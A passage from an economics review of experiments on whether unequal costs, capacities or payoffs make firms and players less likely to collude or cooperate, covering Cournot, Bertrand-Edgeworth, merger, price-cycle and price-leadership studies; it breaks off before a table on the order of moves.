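| Unequal | 12 and 8 | 6 and 4 | 18 or 12 | 39% | 1 of 9 |

Multiplying all of a player's payoffs by the same number does not change the minimum discount factor, which is 0.50 for every player in all three versions. The lower cooperation in the unequal game therefore cannot come from a stronger incentive to cheat. Unequal pairs cooperated significantly less than the equal pairs as a whole, but the difference from the high-payoff pairs alone was not significant at the 5 per cent level.

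Inequality may have delayed cooperation more than prevented it. In the unequal game, the cooperation rate fell to 15 per cent in the early periods, then gradually climbed to about 55 per cent by period 33. This resembles the slow adjustment that Mason and colleagues found in mixed Cournot pairs.

Some players wanted equal earnings. Both players in a pair would have averaged 9 if the better-paid player had always cooperated and the other had defected in every fourth period, but no pair found this pattern. One pair took turns defecting for the last 20 periods and averaged 9 and 6, compared with the 12 and 8 they would have averaged if both had cooperated.

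The lower-paid players were somewhat more likely to break off cooperation. After periods in which both players had cooperated, the lower-paid player alone defected nine times and the better-paid player alone twice. Better-paid players were also more likely to try cooperating again after both had defected, making 28 attempts to the lower-paid players' 11. But these counts come from only a few pairs, and the second difference was not statistically significant. Over the whole experiment, the two kinds of player cooperated at similar rates, 37 and 41 per cent.

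Older experiments reviewed by Beckenkamp and colleagues give mixed support to the idea that the weaker player cooperates less. When Sheposh and Gallo (1973) tripled one player's payoffs, cooperation fell from 39 to 31 per cent overall, with 25 per cent among the lower-paid players and 37 per cent among the others. Andreoni and Varian (1999) found a similar gap, 17 compared with 29 per cent. Croson (1999) found that unequal payoffs reduced cooperation from 78 to 63 per cent, but found no significant difference between the two kinds of player. In games that Murnighan and colleagues ran in 1990, players could send messages, and the better-paid players defected more often.

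A much larger experiment suggests that the weaker player's incentives matter more than inequality itself. Bland, Bochet and colleagues (2023), in *Cooperation Under the Shadow of Inequality*, recruited 770 students for indefinitely repeated games. Mutual cooperation paid both players 9 in one version, both players 6 in another, and one player 9 and the other 6 in a third. In all three, a player earned 10 for defecting alone, 0 for cooperating alone and 3 if both defected. A player who earns 9 from mutual cooperation needs a discount factor of 0.14 to keep cooperating, and a player who earns 6 needs 0.57.

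With a continuation probability of 0.8, students cooperated in the first round 70 per cent of the time when both could earn 9, and 34 per cent when both could earn 6. In the unequal game the rate was 32 per cent. The lower-paid players were not noticeably less cooperative when their partner was better paid, and the better-paid players behaved much like them. About 28 per cent of the better-paid players used strategies that began with cooperation, compared with 79 per cent of players when both could earn 9. A strong incentive to cooperate apparently has little effect when the partner's incentive is weak.

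Bland and colleagues also used separate tasks to measure how much each student disliked earning less than someone else. That dislike was unrelated to cooperation, even among the lower-paid players in the unequal game. Students who disliked earning more than someone else tended to cooperate more, but they did so whether or not the game was unequal. These findings count against Mason's first explanation, at least with regard to envy by the weaker player.

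However, their explanation does not carry over directly to his Cournot market. With proportional output cuts, the low-cost firm has the weaker incentive to collude there, since its minimum discount factor is 0.52 and the high-cost firm's is 0.38. The high-cost firm earns less but has the stronger incentive to restrict output. Based on incentives alone, one would therefore expect the low-cost firm to be more likely to undermine collusion.

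Inequality can also affect what people expect of each other. In *Inequality, social norms and cooperation* (Teyssier and Wieczorek, 2023), 500 online participants chose strategies for a repeated prisoner's dilemma with a continuation probability of 0.95. Each period, they played against a randomly chosen member of their group of 50. In the unequal groups, half the members had twice as much to contribute as the rest. One version divided the gains in proportion to these amounts, which left everyone with the same minimum discount factor as in an equal group.

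Even in this version, participants in unequal groups were less likely to cooperate. They were also less likely to think that others should cooperate or would do so, and these beliefs accounted for most of the drop in cooperation. Advantaged and disadvantaged participants behaved alike. Their expectations were lower even for partners with the same resources. Because participants changed partners every period, this evidence applies more to cooperation in a large population than to collusion between two firms that know each other's history.

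Two of the experiments, by Teyssier and Wieczorek and by Beckenkamp and colleagues, find an effect of inequality that incentives cannot explain. The third, by Bland and colleagues, does not. The design of the games could matter, because players in the first two were unequal even when both defected, whereas players in the third became unequal only by cooperating. The third experiment is large and its results are consistent, so it is hard to maintain that inequality always discourages cooperation. None of the three strongly supports the claim that the weaker party is generally the obstacle to cooperation.

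### From firms to countries

*On Climate Agreements with Asymmetric Countries* (Mason, 2019) applies the Cournot results to international negotiations by treating firms as countries and their output as carbon emissions. A "large" country benefits more from each unit it emits, just as a low-cost firm earns more on each unit it sells. Mason's theory predicts that small countries will make larger percentage cuts. In the data, however, the large players made nearly all the reduction, and combined emissions were indistinguishable from the Nash level.

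He compares this with the history of climate talks. The Kyoto Protocol of 1997 required emission cuts only from developed countries, and developing countries long argued that richer ones should carry most of the burden. The Paris Agreement of 2015 included all countries, so its parties were much more unequal. He thinks the experiment gives reason for pessimism about such agreements.

The paper, however, uses the same 19 equal and 25 mixed pairs and reports the same estimates of 33.21 and 24.51, so it does not independently confirm that weaker parties resist restraint. The wide margin of error also applies to countries as much as to firms. The analogy between firms and countries is strained too. In the model, the damage a country suffers is proportional to both its own emissions and the world total, so a country that stopped emitting would suffer no climate damage. This matches the mathematics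 of a Cournot market, where a low price does not affect a firm that sells nothing, but it leaves out a central feature of climate change, which is that emissions also harm countries that do not produce them.

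## Do unequal capacities lower prices?

In their 2008 experiment, Fonseca and Normann held the number of firms constant and found lower prices when capacities were unequal. The gap was large with three firms and small with two. Differences in collusion explain only part of it. Firms with unequal capacities, unlike those with unequal costs, want the same collusive price, so if unequal capacities hinder collusion, the likely reason is weaker retaliation.

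### Four markets with the same total capacity

The experiment used the four capacity-limited markets introduced earlier, each with 300 buyers, a top price of 100 and 402 units of capacity. Firms had equal capacities in two of the markets (134-134-134 and 201-201) and unequal capacities in the other two (160-134-108 and 268-134). This design separates the effect of having fewer firms (134-134-134 compared with 201-201) from the effect of unequal capacities (201-201 compared with 268-134).

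Six groups played each market for at least 30 periods, after which each period had a 5/6 chance of being followed by another. Participants knew every firm's capacity, kept the same role and rivals throughout, and saw all the prices after each period. Fonseca and Normann excluded the first ten periods from their analysis because people were still learning the game.

The 268-134 market represents an industry after a merger, either between two of three equal firms or between the largest and smallest firms in the 160-134-108 market. The 201-201 market shows what might happen if a competition authority then made the merged firm transfer 67 units to its rival. Each group played only one market, so no participant went through a merger, and every comparison is between different people.

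### The effects of number and inequality

The observed prices below are averages weighted by the number of units sold.

| Capacities | Static Nash price | Minimum discount factor | Observed price | Index of collusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 134-134-134 | 32.00 | 0.33 | 64.69 | 48% |
| 160-134-108 | 47.91 | 0.40 | 43.56 | −8% |
| 201-201 | 66.00 | 0.50 | 78.44 | 37% |
| 268-134 | 83.00 | 0.67 | 73.39 | −57% |

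Fonseca and Normann estimated that having two firms instead of three raised the price by about 20 points, and that unequal capacities lowered it by about 12. Both effects were statistically significant. The estimates weight every posted price equally, regardless of how much the firm sold, so they differ slightly from the gaps in the table.

Each theory is right about only one of these effects. The static Nash equilibrium correctly implies that two firms charge more than three, but wrongly implies that inequality raises prices by about 16 points. The collusion theory correctly implies that unequal firms charge less, but it also implies that three equal firms collude more easily than two, when in fact three equal firms charged less than two. Taken literally, the collusion theory implies that every group could charge 100, because the continuation probability of 0.83 is above all four minimum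 discount factors.

Markets with two firms had higher prices than markets with three but scored lower on the index, whether the firms were equal or unequal. This agrees with the collusion theory but conflicts with Horstmann and colleagues' finding that larger groups collude less, which also covers unequal firms. However, small price differences change the index a lot when the Nash price is close to 100. In the 268-134 market the two benchmarks are only 17 points apart, so a price 10 points below Nash gives a score of −57 per cent.

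The average effect of inequality combines a fall in the selling price of 21 points with three firms and only 5 with two. Collusion theory does not predict this difference, since inequality raises the minimum discount factor much less with three firms (from 0.33 to 0.40) than with two (from 0.50 to 0.67). The difference may be due to chance. In posted prices, the two effects are 12 points apart, and the published standard errors imply a standard error of about 9 points for that difference. With two firms, the effect of inequality is not significant at the 5 per cent level (p = 0.085). Most of the evidence that unequal capacities lower prices therefore comes from the six groups in the 160-134-108 market.

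### Two mergers with the same result

The design contains two mergers that end in the 268-134 market, and their effects on the price are very different.

| Merging firms | Price before | Price after | Observed rise | Rise in the static Nash price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two of three equal firms | 64.69 | 73.39 | 8.70 | 51 |
| Largest and smallest of three unequal firms | 43.56 | 73.39 | 29.83 | 35 |

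When two of three equal firms merge, the loss of a competitor raises the price by 14 points, and the resulting inequality lowers it by 5. The net rise of 9 points is not statistically significant. Fonseca and Normann's main finding, that the merger did not significantly raise prices, applies only to this case. It does not show that the merger was harmless, because the estimated rise in posted prices is 7 points, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from a fall of about 7 to a rise of about 22.

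When the largest and smallest of three unequal firms merge, the average price rises by 30 points, or 68 per cent. Posted prices rise by 25 points. The published standard errors imply a standard error of about 6.4 for this increase, which is roughly four times as large and clearly significant. The inconclusive headline result therefore depends on the assumption that the firms were exactly equal before the merger. Real competitors rarely are, and in the experiment a modest difference in starting sizes was enough to produce a large price increase.

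The two cases are almost the same on a standard measure of concentration, the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, which adds up the squares of the firms' percentage shares. Based on capacity, the index is about 3,330 for the three equal firms and 3,420 for the three unequal ones, and each merger raises it to about 5,560.

Using the second merger to argue for stricter merger control means relying on the low prices in the six 160-134-108 groups. Those prices account for both the large merger effect and most of the inequality effect, so both effects are overstated if these groups happened to be unusually competitive. The two findings are therefore not independent. Anyone who relies on this market to show that inequality lowers prices should also accept that a merger starting from it raises them sharply.

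The proposed remedy moves 67 units of capacity from the merged firm to its rival, which reduces the concentration index from 5,560 to 5,000. But the average price was slightly higher with the remedy (78 in the 201-201 market) than without it (73 in the 268-134 market). Fonseca and Normann conclude that remedies intended to make firms equal can backfire, but their evidence is the same comparison of pairs that was not significant at the 5 per cent level. In *Partial Cartels and Mergers with Heterogeneous Firms*, Gomez-Martinez (2017) simulated a merger between a large and a small firm in markets where firms could form cartels and chat. Prices were about 20 per cent lower after the merger, though the difference was not significant.

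### Were the firms colluding?

Firms that collude tacitly should settle on a common price, most obviously 100 in these markets, and keep charging it. In the two markets with equal firms, all the firms in a group charged the same price in only 12 of 480 cases, and that price was 100 in two of the 12. No group kept to a common price for two consecutive periods.

Harrington, Hernan-Gonzalez and Kujal (2013) point out in *The Relative Efficacy of Price Announcements and Express Communication for Collusion* that high average prices can also result from failed attempts to collude, or from firms that choose prices at random and sometimes choose high ones. They examined the individual prices from Fonseca and Normann's 2012 Bertrand experiment and found very little coordination, even among the pairs who charged about 50 without talking.

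Even a firm that cared only about the current period could have chosen almost any of the prices observed in the equal markets. In the 201-201 market, the lowest price worth charging is about 49. Any price above that can be a firm's best choice if it expects its rival to charge slightly more. Only one of 300 prices in this market was below 49. With three equal firms, the lowest price worth charging is 24, and only five of 360 prices were below it. The high prices in the equal markets are consistent with collusion but do not prove it.

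Prices in the unequal markets are harder to explain because many were lower than any firm had reason to charge. In the 268-134 market, the large firm would earn less than its guaranteed 16,600 by selling all its units at any price below 62. A small firm that understands this can sell all its own units at just under 62, so it has no reason to go lower. Yet 90 of the 516 prices in this market were below 62. In the 160-134-108 market, 203 of the 567 prices were below the corresponding floor of 36.

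The large firms made little use of their protected customers. In the static Nash equilibrium, the large firm in the 268-134 market charges 100 half the time, but in the experiment large firms did so only 11 per cent of the time. Their median price was 74, compared with 70 for the small firms. At a price of 74, a large firm earns 19,832 if it is the cheaper one and 12,284 if it is not, so it must be cheaper more than 57 per cent of the time to beat the 16,600 it is guaranteed by charging 100. Since half of the small firms' prices were 70 or less, a large firm that could not predict its rival's next price would have earned more by charging 100 than 74.

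The three unequal firms also set prices as if their capacities hardly mattered. Theory predicts median prices of about 50, 45 and 42 for the large, medium and small firms, but the observed medians were 49, 50 and 50. Fonseca and Normann could not reject that all three types chose from the same distribution of prices.

A failure to deter cheating would bring prices down to the static Nash level, but in both unequal markets they fell below it. In the 268-134 market, the two firms together earned about 22,000 per period, compared with 24,900 in the Nash equilibrium. At least part of the effect of inequality must therefore come from firms competing harder than their own short-run interests required. It is unclear why they did so, but people running a large firm may have disliked leaving capacity idle while a smaller rival sold out at almost the same price.

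Fonseca and Normann acknowledge that neither theory describes individual choices well. They defend comparing average prices as a test of which theory ranks the markets correctly, with firms behaving "as if" they followed one or the other. That approach is reasonable for predicting the direction of an effect, but it gives less support to the claim that weaker retaliation causes the effect.

### Price cycles

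The economist Francis Edgeworth described another way firms with limited capacity might behave. Each firm assumes that its rival will repeat its last price, and slightly undercuts that price. In the 201-201 market, two firms that start at 100 would cut their prices to 99, then 98, and so on until about 49, when it becomes more profitable to charge 100 and sell to the 99 leftover buyers. One firm then returns to 100, its rival sets a price just below, and the cycle begins again. Economists call this behaviour myopic because the firms ignore how their rivals will respond. Prices are well above the competitive level much of the time, even though no firm threatens to retaliate.

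Kruse, Reynolds and colleagues (1994) tested this idea in *Bertrand-Edgeworth Competition in Experimental Markets*. Groups of four sellers set prices for 60 periods, with three levels of total capacity and three levels of information about demand and rivals' costs. The experiment compared four theories: competitive pricing, static Nash equilibrium, tacit collusion and Edgeworth cycles. None fitted completely. Edgeworth cycles fitted best, and were the only theory that could account for how prices rose and fell over time in most groups.

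In their 2013 experiment, Fonseca and Normann studied how spare capacity affects these cycles. They ran six new markets with 96 students at the University of Exeter and added data from the two equal markets of 2008. All the firms in a market had the same capacity. If prices pass evenly through a whole cycle, the average is halfway between the lowest price and 100.

| Capacities | Lowest price in the cycle | Average price in the cycle | Static Nash price | Observed price |
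|---|---|---|---|---|
| 175-175 | 71 | 86 | 84 | 85 |
| 201-201 | 49 | 75 | 69 | 78 |
| 225-225 | 33 | 67 | 55 | 61 |
| 250-250 | 20 | 60 | 40 | 54 |
| 300-300 | 0 | 50 | 0 | 40 |
| 116-116-116 | 59 | 79 | 70 | 74 |
| 134-134-134 | 24 | 62 | 37 | 65 |
| 150-150-150 | 0 | 50 | 0 | 42 |

The Nash prices for the 201-201 and 134-134-134 markets are a little higher than in the 2008 paper because Fonseca and Normann this time took into account that participants could choose only whole numbers. This correction lowers the index of collusion from 37 to 30 per cent for the pairs and from 48 to 44 per cent for the groups of three.

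The cycle theory comes closer to the observed price in five of the eight markets, and the Nash price is slightly closer in the other three. The difference is greatest in the 300-300 and 150-150-150 markets, where a firm's rivals can serve every buyer. The Nash price there is zero, but observed prices averaged about 40. A firm that charges zero earns nothing, so it can jump to 100 without losing any profit, and its rivals can then raise their prices too.

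One participant described this reasoning in a questionnaire after the experiment. She undercut her rival by small amounts until its price reached about 30, then switched to 100, because the 75 leftover buyers would guarantee her a profit of 7,500. The 75 leftover buyers show that she was in the 225-225 market, where the theoretical turning point is 33.

Few groups can have followed the theory exactly, though, because undercutting by one point at a time from 100 to 49 takes about 50 periods, longer than most sessions would be expected to last. Fonseca and Normann estimated that participants in pairs moved, on average, 47 per cent of the way towards the price predicted by the cycle theory, and those in groups of three moved 40 per cent of the way. Kruse and colleagues had also found that most sellers adjusted only partially.

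These estimates are weaker evidence for cycles than they appear. If both firms in a pair drew a new price at random every period, a firm with an unusually high or low price would tend to charge something closer to the average in the next period. The same calculation would then show firms moving about halfway towards the predicted price, even though neither was responding to the other. The average prices and the participant's account are better evidence for the cycle theory.

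Fonseca and Normann found little tacit collusion in the 2013 data. Both firms in a pair charged 100 in 3 per cent of periods, and most of these periods came from one group in the 175-175 market. No group of three ever charged a common price. Firms tried to collude more often when they had little spare capacity. In the 175-175 market, 31 per cent of prices were 100, compared with 4 per cent in the 300-300 market. A firm that charges more than its rival still sells 125 units in the 175-175 market, so it loses much less by trying alone than it would in the 300-300 market, where it sells nothing.

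Cycles were also more pronounced when there was little spare capacity. Fonseca and Normann suggest that being predictable then does firms less harm, and they call the cycle an imperfect form of tacit collusion. That stretches the usual meaning of the term, because firms in a cycle undercut each other whenever it is profitable rather than holding back for fear of retaliation. The effect on buyers may still be similar to that of collusion. Economists have found such cycles in retail petrol prices, and according to *Algorithmic Collusion is Algorithm Orchestration* (2025), simple learning algorithms can also produce them when they take turns changing prices.

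The price-cycle model in *Oligopoly Pricing* (Bos and Marini, 2022) does not explain why unequal firms charged less in 2008. In this model, the largest firm is the first to stop undercutting because it has the most to gain from the leftover buyers, so its size determines how low prices go. A merger that creates a larger leading firm should therefore raise the whole cycle, while a merger among smaller firms should leave it unchanged. For the 2008 markets, the model predicts average prices of 68 in the 160-134-108 market and 81 in the 268-134 market, but the observed prices were 44 and 73. Its predictions are within four points of the observed prices in both equal markets. However, both this model and the static Nash equilibrium are wrong about the effect of inequality because they assume that large firms take advantage of the customers whom their rivals cannot serve.

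### Unequal capacity without a change in the Nash price

In the 2008 markets, inequality changed both the firms' short-run incentives and their ability to retaliate. Harrington and colleagues used a market in which inequality changed neither. Their firms had plenty of capacity, but each could produce only a limited number of units at a cost of 10, and every further unit cost 54. In equal pairs, each firm could produce 12 units at the lower cost. In unequal pairs, one firm could produce 18 and the other 6.

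At the joint-profit-maximising price of 102, buyers want 48 units, so each firm sells 24 if they share the market equally. Even the larger firm has fewer than 24 cheap units, so an extra unit costs either firm 54. The firm with more cheap units earns more, but gains no more than its rival from undercutting. The static Nash price is 54 or 55 in both equal and unequal pairs. If firms punish cheating by returning to that price, inequality does not affect the minimum discount factor for collusion either.

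Twelve equal and 13 unequal pairs played for at least 40 periods and could not communicate. The equal pairs charged 66.7 on average, and the unequal pairs charged 61.5. Unequal pairs also charged less in the 2008 experiment, but the difference here is not significant at the 5 per cent level (p = 0.103). In the second 20 periods, the averages were 69.5 and 63.0 (p = 0.128). If the difference is real, weaker retaliation or a change in short-run incentives cannot explain it. A more likely cause is that splitting sales equally no longer gives equal profits, so the firms have a less obvious arrangement to settle on.

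## When do unequal costs leave prices as high or higher?

Unequal costs do not lower prices in every experiment. Argenton and Müller (2012), in *Collusion in experimental Bertrand duopolies with convex costs*, ran repeated Bertrand markets in which each extra unit cost a firm more to make than the one before. Some pairs of firms had equal costs, while others had costs that differed by varying amounts. They found no evidence that equal pairs colluded more. If anything, unequal pairs settled on higher prices and earned higher profits.

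The working-paper version, *Collusion in Experimental Bertrand Duopolies with Convex Costs* (2009), also varied whether participants had complete information about profits. This information did not affect equal pairs' prices or how quickly they settled, but it raised average prices in unequal pairs and helped them settle sooner. By contrast, Mason and Phillips had found that in Cournot markets such information helped only equal pairs to restrict output.

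### A market with many equilibria

In an ordinary Bertrand market, a firm that undercuts its rival serves the extra customers at the same unit cost. When unit costs rise with output and firms must serve everyone who wants to buy, winning all the customers can leave a firm worse off, so many prices can be static Nash equilibria.

*Robustness to strategic uncertainty in price competition* (Andersson, Argenton and Weibull, 2010) gives an example with two identical firms. At a price of p, buyers want 10 − p units, and making q units costs a firm q²/2. The table shows what a firm earns if both charge the same price, and what it earns if it charges very slightly less than the other and has to serve every buyer.

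| Price | Profit when sharing the market | Profit after undercutting |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.0 | −16.0 |
| 3 | 4.4 | −3.5 |
| 4 | 7.5 | 6.0 |
| 5 | 9.4 | 12.5 |
| 6 | 10.0 | 16.0 |

At a price of 4, undercutting doubles a firm's sales from 3 units to 6 but quadruples its costs from 4.5 to 18. A firm that raised its price would sell nothing. Neither firm therefore gains by changing its price alone, and this holds at every common price from 2 to 4.29. Above 4.29, undercutting raises a firm's profit, so the firms would have to collude to sustain the price of 6 that maximizes their joint profit. But they could move from 2 to 4 without any threat of retaliation, and each would earn 7.5 instead of nothing. Prices in this kind of market may therefore be higher only because the firms have found a more profitable static equilibrium.

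Andersson and colleagues argue that firms slightly uncertain about their rival's price will be drawn to the one price in the range at which a firm serving every customer would just break even, which is 3.33 in the example. Below that price, a firm loses money if its rival charges slightly more, because it then has to serve everyone. Above it, a firm can cut its price slightly so that it still has customers if its rival charges slightly less than expected, and it still makes a profit if it ends up serving everyone.

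Experiments with equal firms support this. In *24. Pricing in Bertrand competition with increasing marginal costs*, Abbink and Brandts (2008) studied groups of two, three and four identical firms. With three or four firms, the most common market price was 24, the lowest Nash price that carried no risk of a loss. Pairs often reached the joint-profit maximum, but they also tended to price at 24. Andersson and colleagues report that the safe price was also prominent among Argenton and Müller's equal pairs when they had complete information.

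Unequal costs change the range of Nash prices. Suppose one firm in the example is a high-cost firm, which pays q² to produce q units, twice as much as the low-cost firm.

| Pair | Lowest Nash price | Highest Nash price |
|---|---|---|
| Two low-cost firms | 2.00 | 4.29 |
| One of each | 3.33 | 4.29 |
| Two high-cost firms | 3.33 | 6.00 |

The unequal pair has the narrowest range of equilibrium prices, because the high-cost firm would lose money at the lowest prices and the low-cost firm would undercut the highest ones. With fewer equilibria, the firms may find it easier to settle on one. Whether they charge more than an equal pair depends on that pair's costs, since the unequal pair's range covers the upper part of the range for two low-cost firms but the lower part of the range for two high-cost firms.

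The high-cost firm also has less reason to cheat. At a price of 6, it earns 8 whether it shares the market or serves everyone, so only the low-cost firm gains by undercutting. The two firms also no longer have the same safe price, since the low-cost firm breaks even on the whole market at 3.33 and the high-cost firm at 5. If the high-cost firm is cautious and charges at least 5, the low-cost firm can raise its price without losing customers. The low-cost firm is more likely to realise this if it knows its rival's profits, which may be why this information raised prices only in unequal pairs.

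These costs are illustrative, not the ones in Argenton and Müller's experiment. They show how inequality could help firms coordinate in such a market, but they don't establish that it did so for this reason in the experiment.

### The size of the cost gap

When unit costs are constant, theory predicts an equilibrium in which the low-cost firm charges the high-cost firm's unit cost, or just below it, and serves the whole market. The price should not depend on how much lower that firm's own costs are. *Bertrand competition with asymmetric costs* (2012) reports laboratory evidence that supports this equilibrium.

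Dugar and Mitra (2009), in *The Size of the Cost Asymmetry and Bertrand Competition*, tested the prediction in three markets that differed only in the low-cost firm's unit cost. Average prices were further above the Nash price when the cost gap between the firms was smaller. Both findings can be right if the static equilibrium predicts prices well only when the gap is large.

A low-cost firm with a small cost advantage has less to lose by trying a higher price. Suppose the high-cost firm's unit cost is 50 and buyers want a fixed number of units. A low-cost firm with a unit cost of 10 earns 40 per unit at a price of 50 and would earn 50 at a price of 60. The higher price is worth trying only if the firm has at least an 80 per cent chance of remaining the cheaper seller. If its unit cost is 40, it earns 10 at the lower price and 20 at the higher one, so a 50 per cent chance is enough.

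Dugar and Mitra later developed this idea into a quantal response model, in which people usually choose the more profitable option but sometimes make mistakes, and make a mistake less often the more profit it would lose them. In the most common version of these models, the probability that a player chooses a price is proportional to e raised to the power λ × expected profit. If λ is zero, the player chooses at random, and if it is very large, the player almost always chooses the most profitable price. Each player's expected profit takes the other's mistakes into account.

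In the static equilibrium, the high-cost firm sells nothing and earns nothing, so it loses no profit by setting its price too high. In a quantal response model, it will therefore often charge well above its cost. The low-cost firm then has a real chance of selling at a higher price, and is more willing to risk charging one when its cost advantage is small.

Dugar and Mitra's result contradicts the static theory, but it fits the usual view that inequality lowers prices, since the least unequal pairs charged the most. It does not show that those pairs colluded, because the quantal response explanation works even if the firms meet only once.

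### Price-matching guarantees

Another price-setting experiment supports the usual view more directly. In *An Experimental Examination of Competitor-Based Price Matching Guarantees*, Pate and Datta (2006) let firms promise to match a rival's lower price. Such a promise removes the rival's reason to undercut, because the firm's price would fall too and no customers would switch.

The experiment involved 208 students at Purdue University. Each pair of firms served ten simulated buyers, who would each buy one unit for up to $10. Participants met a new rival every four periods. When guarantees were available, they usually decided at the start of each pairing whether to offer one. The table shows each firm's profit per period if it competes and if both charge $10. The average prices for the unequal pairs come from the eight sessions in which participants experienced both cost gaps.

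| Unit costs | Low-cost firm: competing, colluding | High-cost firm: competing, colluding | Average price with guarantees |
|---|---|---|---|
| $5 and $5 | $0, $25 | $0, $25 | Close to $10 |
| $2 and $5 | $29.90, $40 | $0, $25 | $8.55 |
| $2 and $8 | $59.90, $40 | $0, $10 | $8.46 |

The first two markets have almost the same static Nash price, about $5, and both firms in each would prefer to charge $10. Without guarantees, prices fell towards $5 faster in the unequal-cost market than in the equal-cost one, and with guarantees they rose more slowly. Prices reached $10 within eight periods in the four most comparable equal-cost sessions, but only three of the eight sessions with costs of $2 and $5 ever reached and held that price.

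Pate and Datta suggest that this difference arose because the low-cost firm was harder to persuade to collude. It could count on earning almost $30 by competing and gained only about $10 more by colluding, which also required it to trust its rival to behave sensibly. A stronger temptation to cheat cannot explain the difference, because a firm gains nothing by undercutting a rival that has promised to match its price.

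When costs were $2 and $8, the low-cost firm earned more by competing than by sharing the market at $10. The average price was nevertheless $8.46, almost the same as with costs of $2 and $5. But that average was only 23 per cent of the way from the static Nash price of $7.99 to $10, compared with 71 per cent for the smaller cost gap.

About half of the high-cost firms in this market offered a guarantee, even though it exposed them to losses. They may have hoped to force their rival to share the market. If the low-cost firm charges $7.99, a high-cost firm that has promised to match sells five units at a loss of one cent each. But the low-cost firm then earns only $29.95 and cannot win the other five buyers while the guarantee lasts, so its best response is to charge $10 for the remaining three periods. Pate and Datta found no evidence that this worked, since low-cost firms did not charge significantly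 more in those periods than in the first.

The comparison between equal and unequal pairs is weakened by a difference in design. In the main sessions with unequal costs, participants switched between low and high costs every four periods, while costs in the equal sessions never changed. Confusion could therefore explain some of the slow rise in prices. Prices in the unequal sessions averaged $7.94 in the first 24 periods with guarantees and $9.12 in the next 24, so longer experience might have closed much of the gap. Pate and Datta ran further sessions in which participants kept the same costs for 12 or 24 periods, and prices again rose over time.

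### The average across experiments

Engel combined 657 experimental treatments from 140 papers. He measured collusion by how far along the range from perfect competition to the joint-profit maximum each outcome fell, and gave more weight to treatments with more independent groups. Markets with equal firms averaged 49.7 per cent on this scale, and those with unequal firms scored 1.5 points lower. The 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about 8 points lower to 5 points higher. If treatments from the same paper are not treated as independent, the interval widens to between 16 points lower and 13 points higher.

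This effect is much smaller than that of the number of firms, since markets with four firms scored 26 points lower than markets with two. Engel concludes that experiments do not support the claim in the European merger guidelines that similar firms find it easier to coordinate. But the estimate compares all equal markets with all unequal ones, without adjusting for other differences between them. For example, markets in which firms sold partly different products scored 19 points higher than markets with identical products. If partly different products were more common in the unequal markets, they could hide a reduction in scores caused by inequality.

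Engel's benchmark can also hide the effect. Mason's low-cost Cournot pairs scored 35 per cent and his mixed pairs 19 per cent when collusion was measured from the static Nash equilibrium. On Engel's scale, which starts from the perfectly competitive output of 96 units in both markets, they scored 78 and 80 per cent. Engel wanted to judge how much buyers lose, and his scale is suitable for that. It is less suitable for judging whether unequal costs make firms collude less, because unequal costs can change the Nash equilibrium.

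### Does the type of game explain the disagreement?

Results from Cournot experiments are more consistent than those from price-setting experiments. *Cournot meets Bayes-Nash* (2023) adds to the evidence from Mason and colleagues. Its subjects faced the same rival for many periods, and pairs with equal costs and complete information partly colluded. When costs differed even slightly, average outputs were very close to the static Nash equilibrium. Such a small difference can barely change the incentive to cheat or the gains from colluding, but it may matter because it removes the obvious solution of equal outputs and equal profits.

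The table sorts the experiments that compared equal and unequal firms by three features of the game.

| Experiment | Firms choose | Static Nash equilibria | Same preferred collusive price? | Effect of inequality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mason and colleagues | Quantities | One | No | Less collusion |
| *Cournot meets Bayes-Nash* | Quantities | One | No | Little or no collusion |
| Fonseca and Normann, 2008 | Prices | One, with random prices | Yes | Lower prices |
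| Harrington and colleagues | Prices | Two, one point apart | Yes | Lower prices, not significant |
| Pate and Datta, costs of $2 and $5 | Prices | One | Yes | Lower prices |
| Argenton and Müller | Prices | Many | Probably not | Similar or higher prices |

Price-setting experiments have produced both results, so whether firms choose prices or quantities does not explain the disagreement. However, *Bertrand colludes more than Cournot* (2007), a review of earlier experiments, argues that tacit collusion is often significantly greater when firms choose prices.

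Disagreement over the best price does not explain the difference in results either. Inequality lowered prices in two experiments where both firms wanted the same price. It did not lower them in markets like the example with rising costs, where the low-cost firm would prefer to share the market at a price of 6 and the high-cost firm at 6.67.

The number of static equilibria fits the pattern best. When there is only one, or two that are almost identical, equal firms have an obvious way to improve on it together, which inequality removes. When there are many, even equal firms have to work out which one to play, and inequality may narrow the choice. But only Argenton and Müller's experiment combines unequal firms with many equilibria, and its markets also differ in having rising costs, which make it less profitable to take a rival's customers. Either feature could explain why inequality did not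 lower prices there. An experiment could separate the two explanations by keeping rising costs but letting firms turn customers away, with costs and demand chosen so that only one equilibrium remains.

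## Does a clear leader help or hurt restraint?

Unequal firms often have no obvious price or output to settle on. A firm that moves first could provide one, since its rivals would see its choice and only have to respond. Whether this helps depends on whether the firms set prices or quantities. A firm's best response to a rival's price increase is usually to charge more as well, but its best response to a rival's output cut is to produce more. Economists therefore call prices strategic complements and quantities strategic substitutes.

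### Following a price and yielding to a quantity

Two experiments let pairs of firms with unequal costs choose when to act. Each firm could commit in the first period or wait until the second, when it would see anything its rival had already done. If both chose the same period, neither saw the other's decision before making its own.

In *Endogenous Price Leadership with Asymmetric Costs* (Fonseca, 2019), two firms set prices for similar but not identical products. The low-cost firm paid 2 per unit and the high-cost firm paid 8. The number of units each firm sold was 20 minus its own price plus half its rival's price. The profits below follow from these figures.

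| Outcome | Low-cost firm: price, profit | High-cost firm: price, profit |
|---|---|---|
| Simultaneous choice (static Nash) | 15, 176 | 17, 95 |
| Low-cost firm leads | 16, 182 | 18, 100 |
| High-cost firm leads | 16, 196 | 20, 96 |
| Joint-profit maximum | 21, 200 | 23, 113 |

Both firms gain no matter which one leads, but each gains more as the follower. The leader has to charge more than its own best reply to get the other firm to raise its price, while the follower chooses its best reply. The gains are modest. When the low-cost firm leads, both prices rise by one point, whereas they would rise by six points at the joint-profit maximum.

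In *Playing Cournot although they shouldn't*, Fonseca, Huck and Normann (2005) ran the same timing game in a Cournot market with unit costs of 6 and 8.

| Outcome | Low-cost firm: output, profit | High-cost firm: output, profit |
|---|---|---|
| Simultaneous choice (static Nash) | 9, 72 | 7, 42 |
| Low-cost firm leads | 13, 85 | 5, 20 |
| High-cost firm leads | 7, 49 | 10, 50 |

Here the leader gains by producing more, and the follower produces less because the price would otherwise fall too far. If the low-cost firm leads, the high-cost firm loses more than half its profit. Leadership also reduces restraint, since total output rises from 16 to 18, further above the 12 that would maximize joint profit.

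In both games, the low-cost firm is in theory more likely to lead because committing early is less risky for it. The table shows how often each order of moves occurred.

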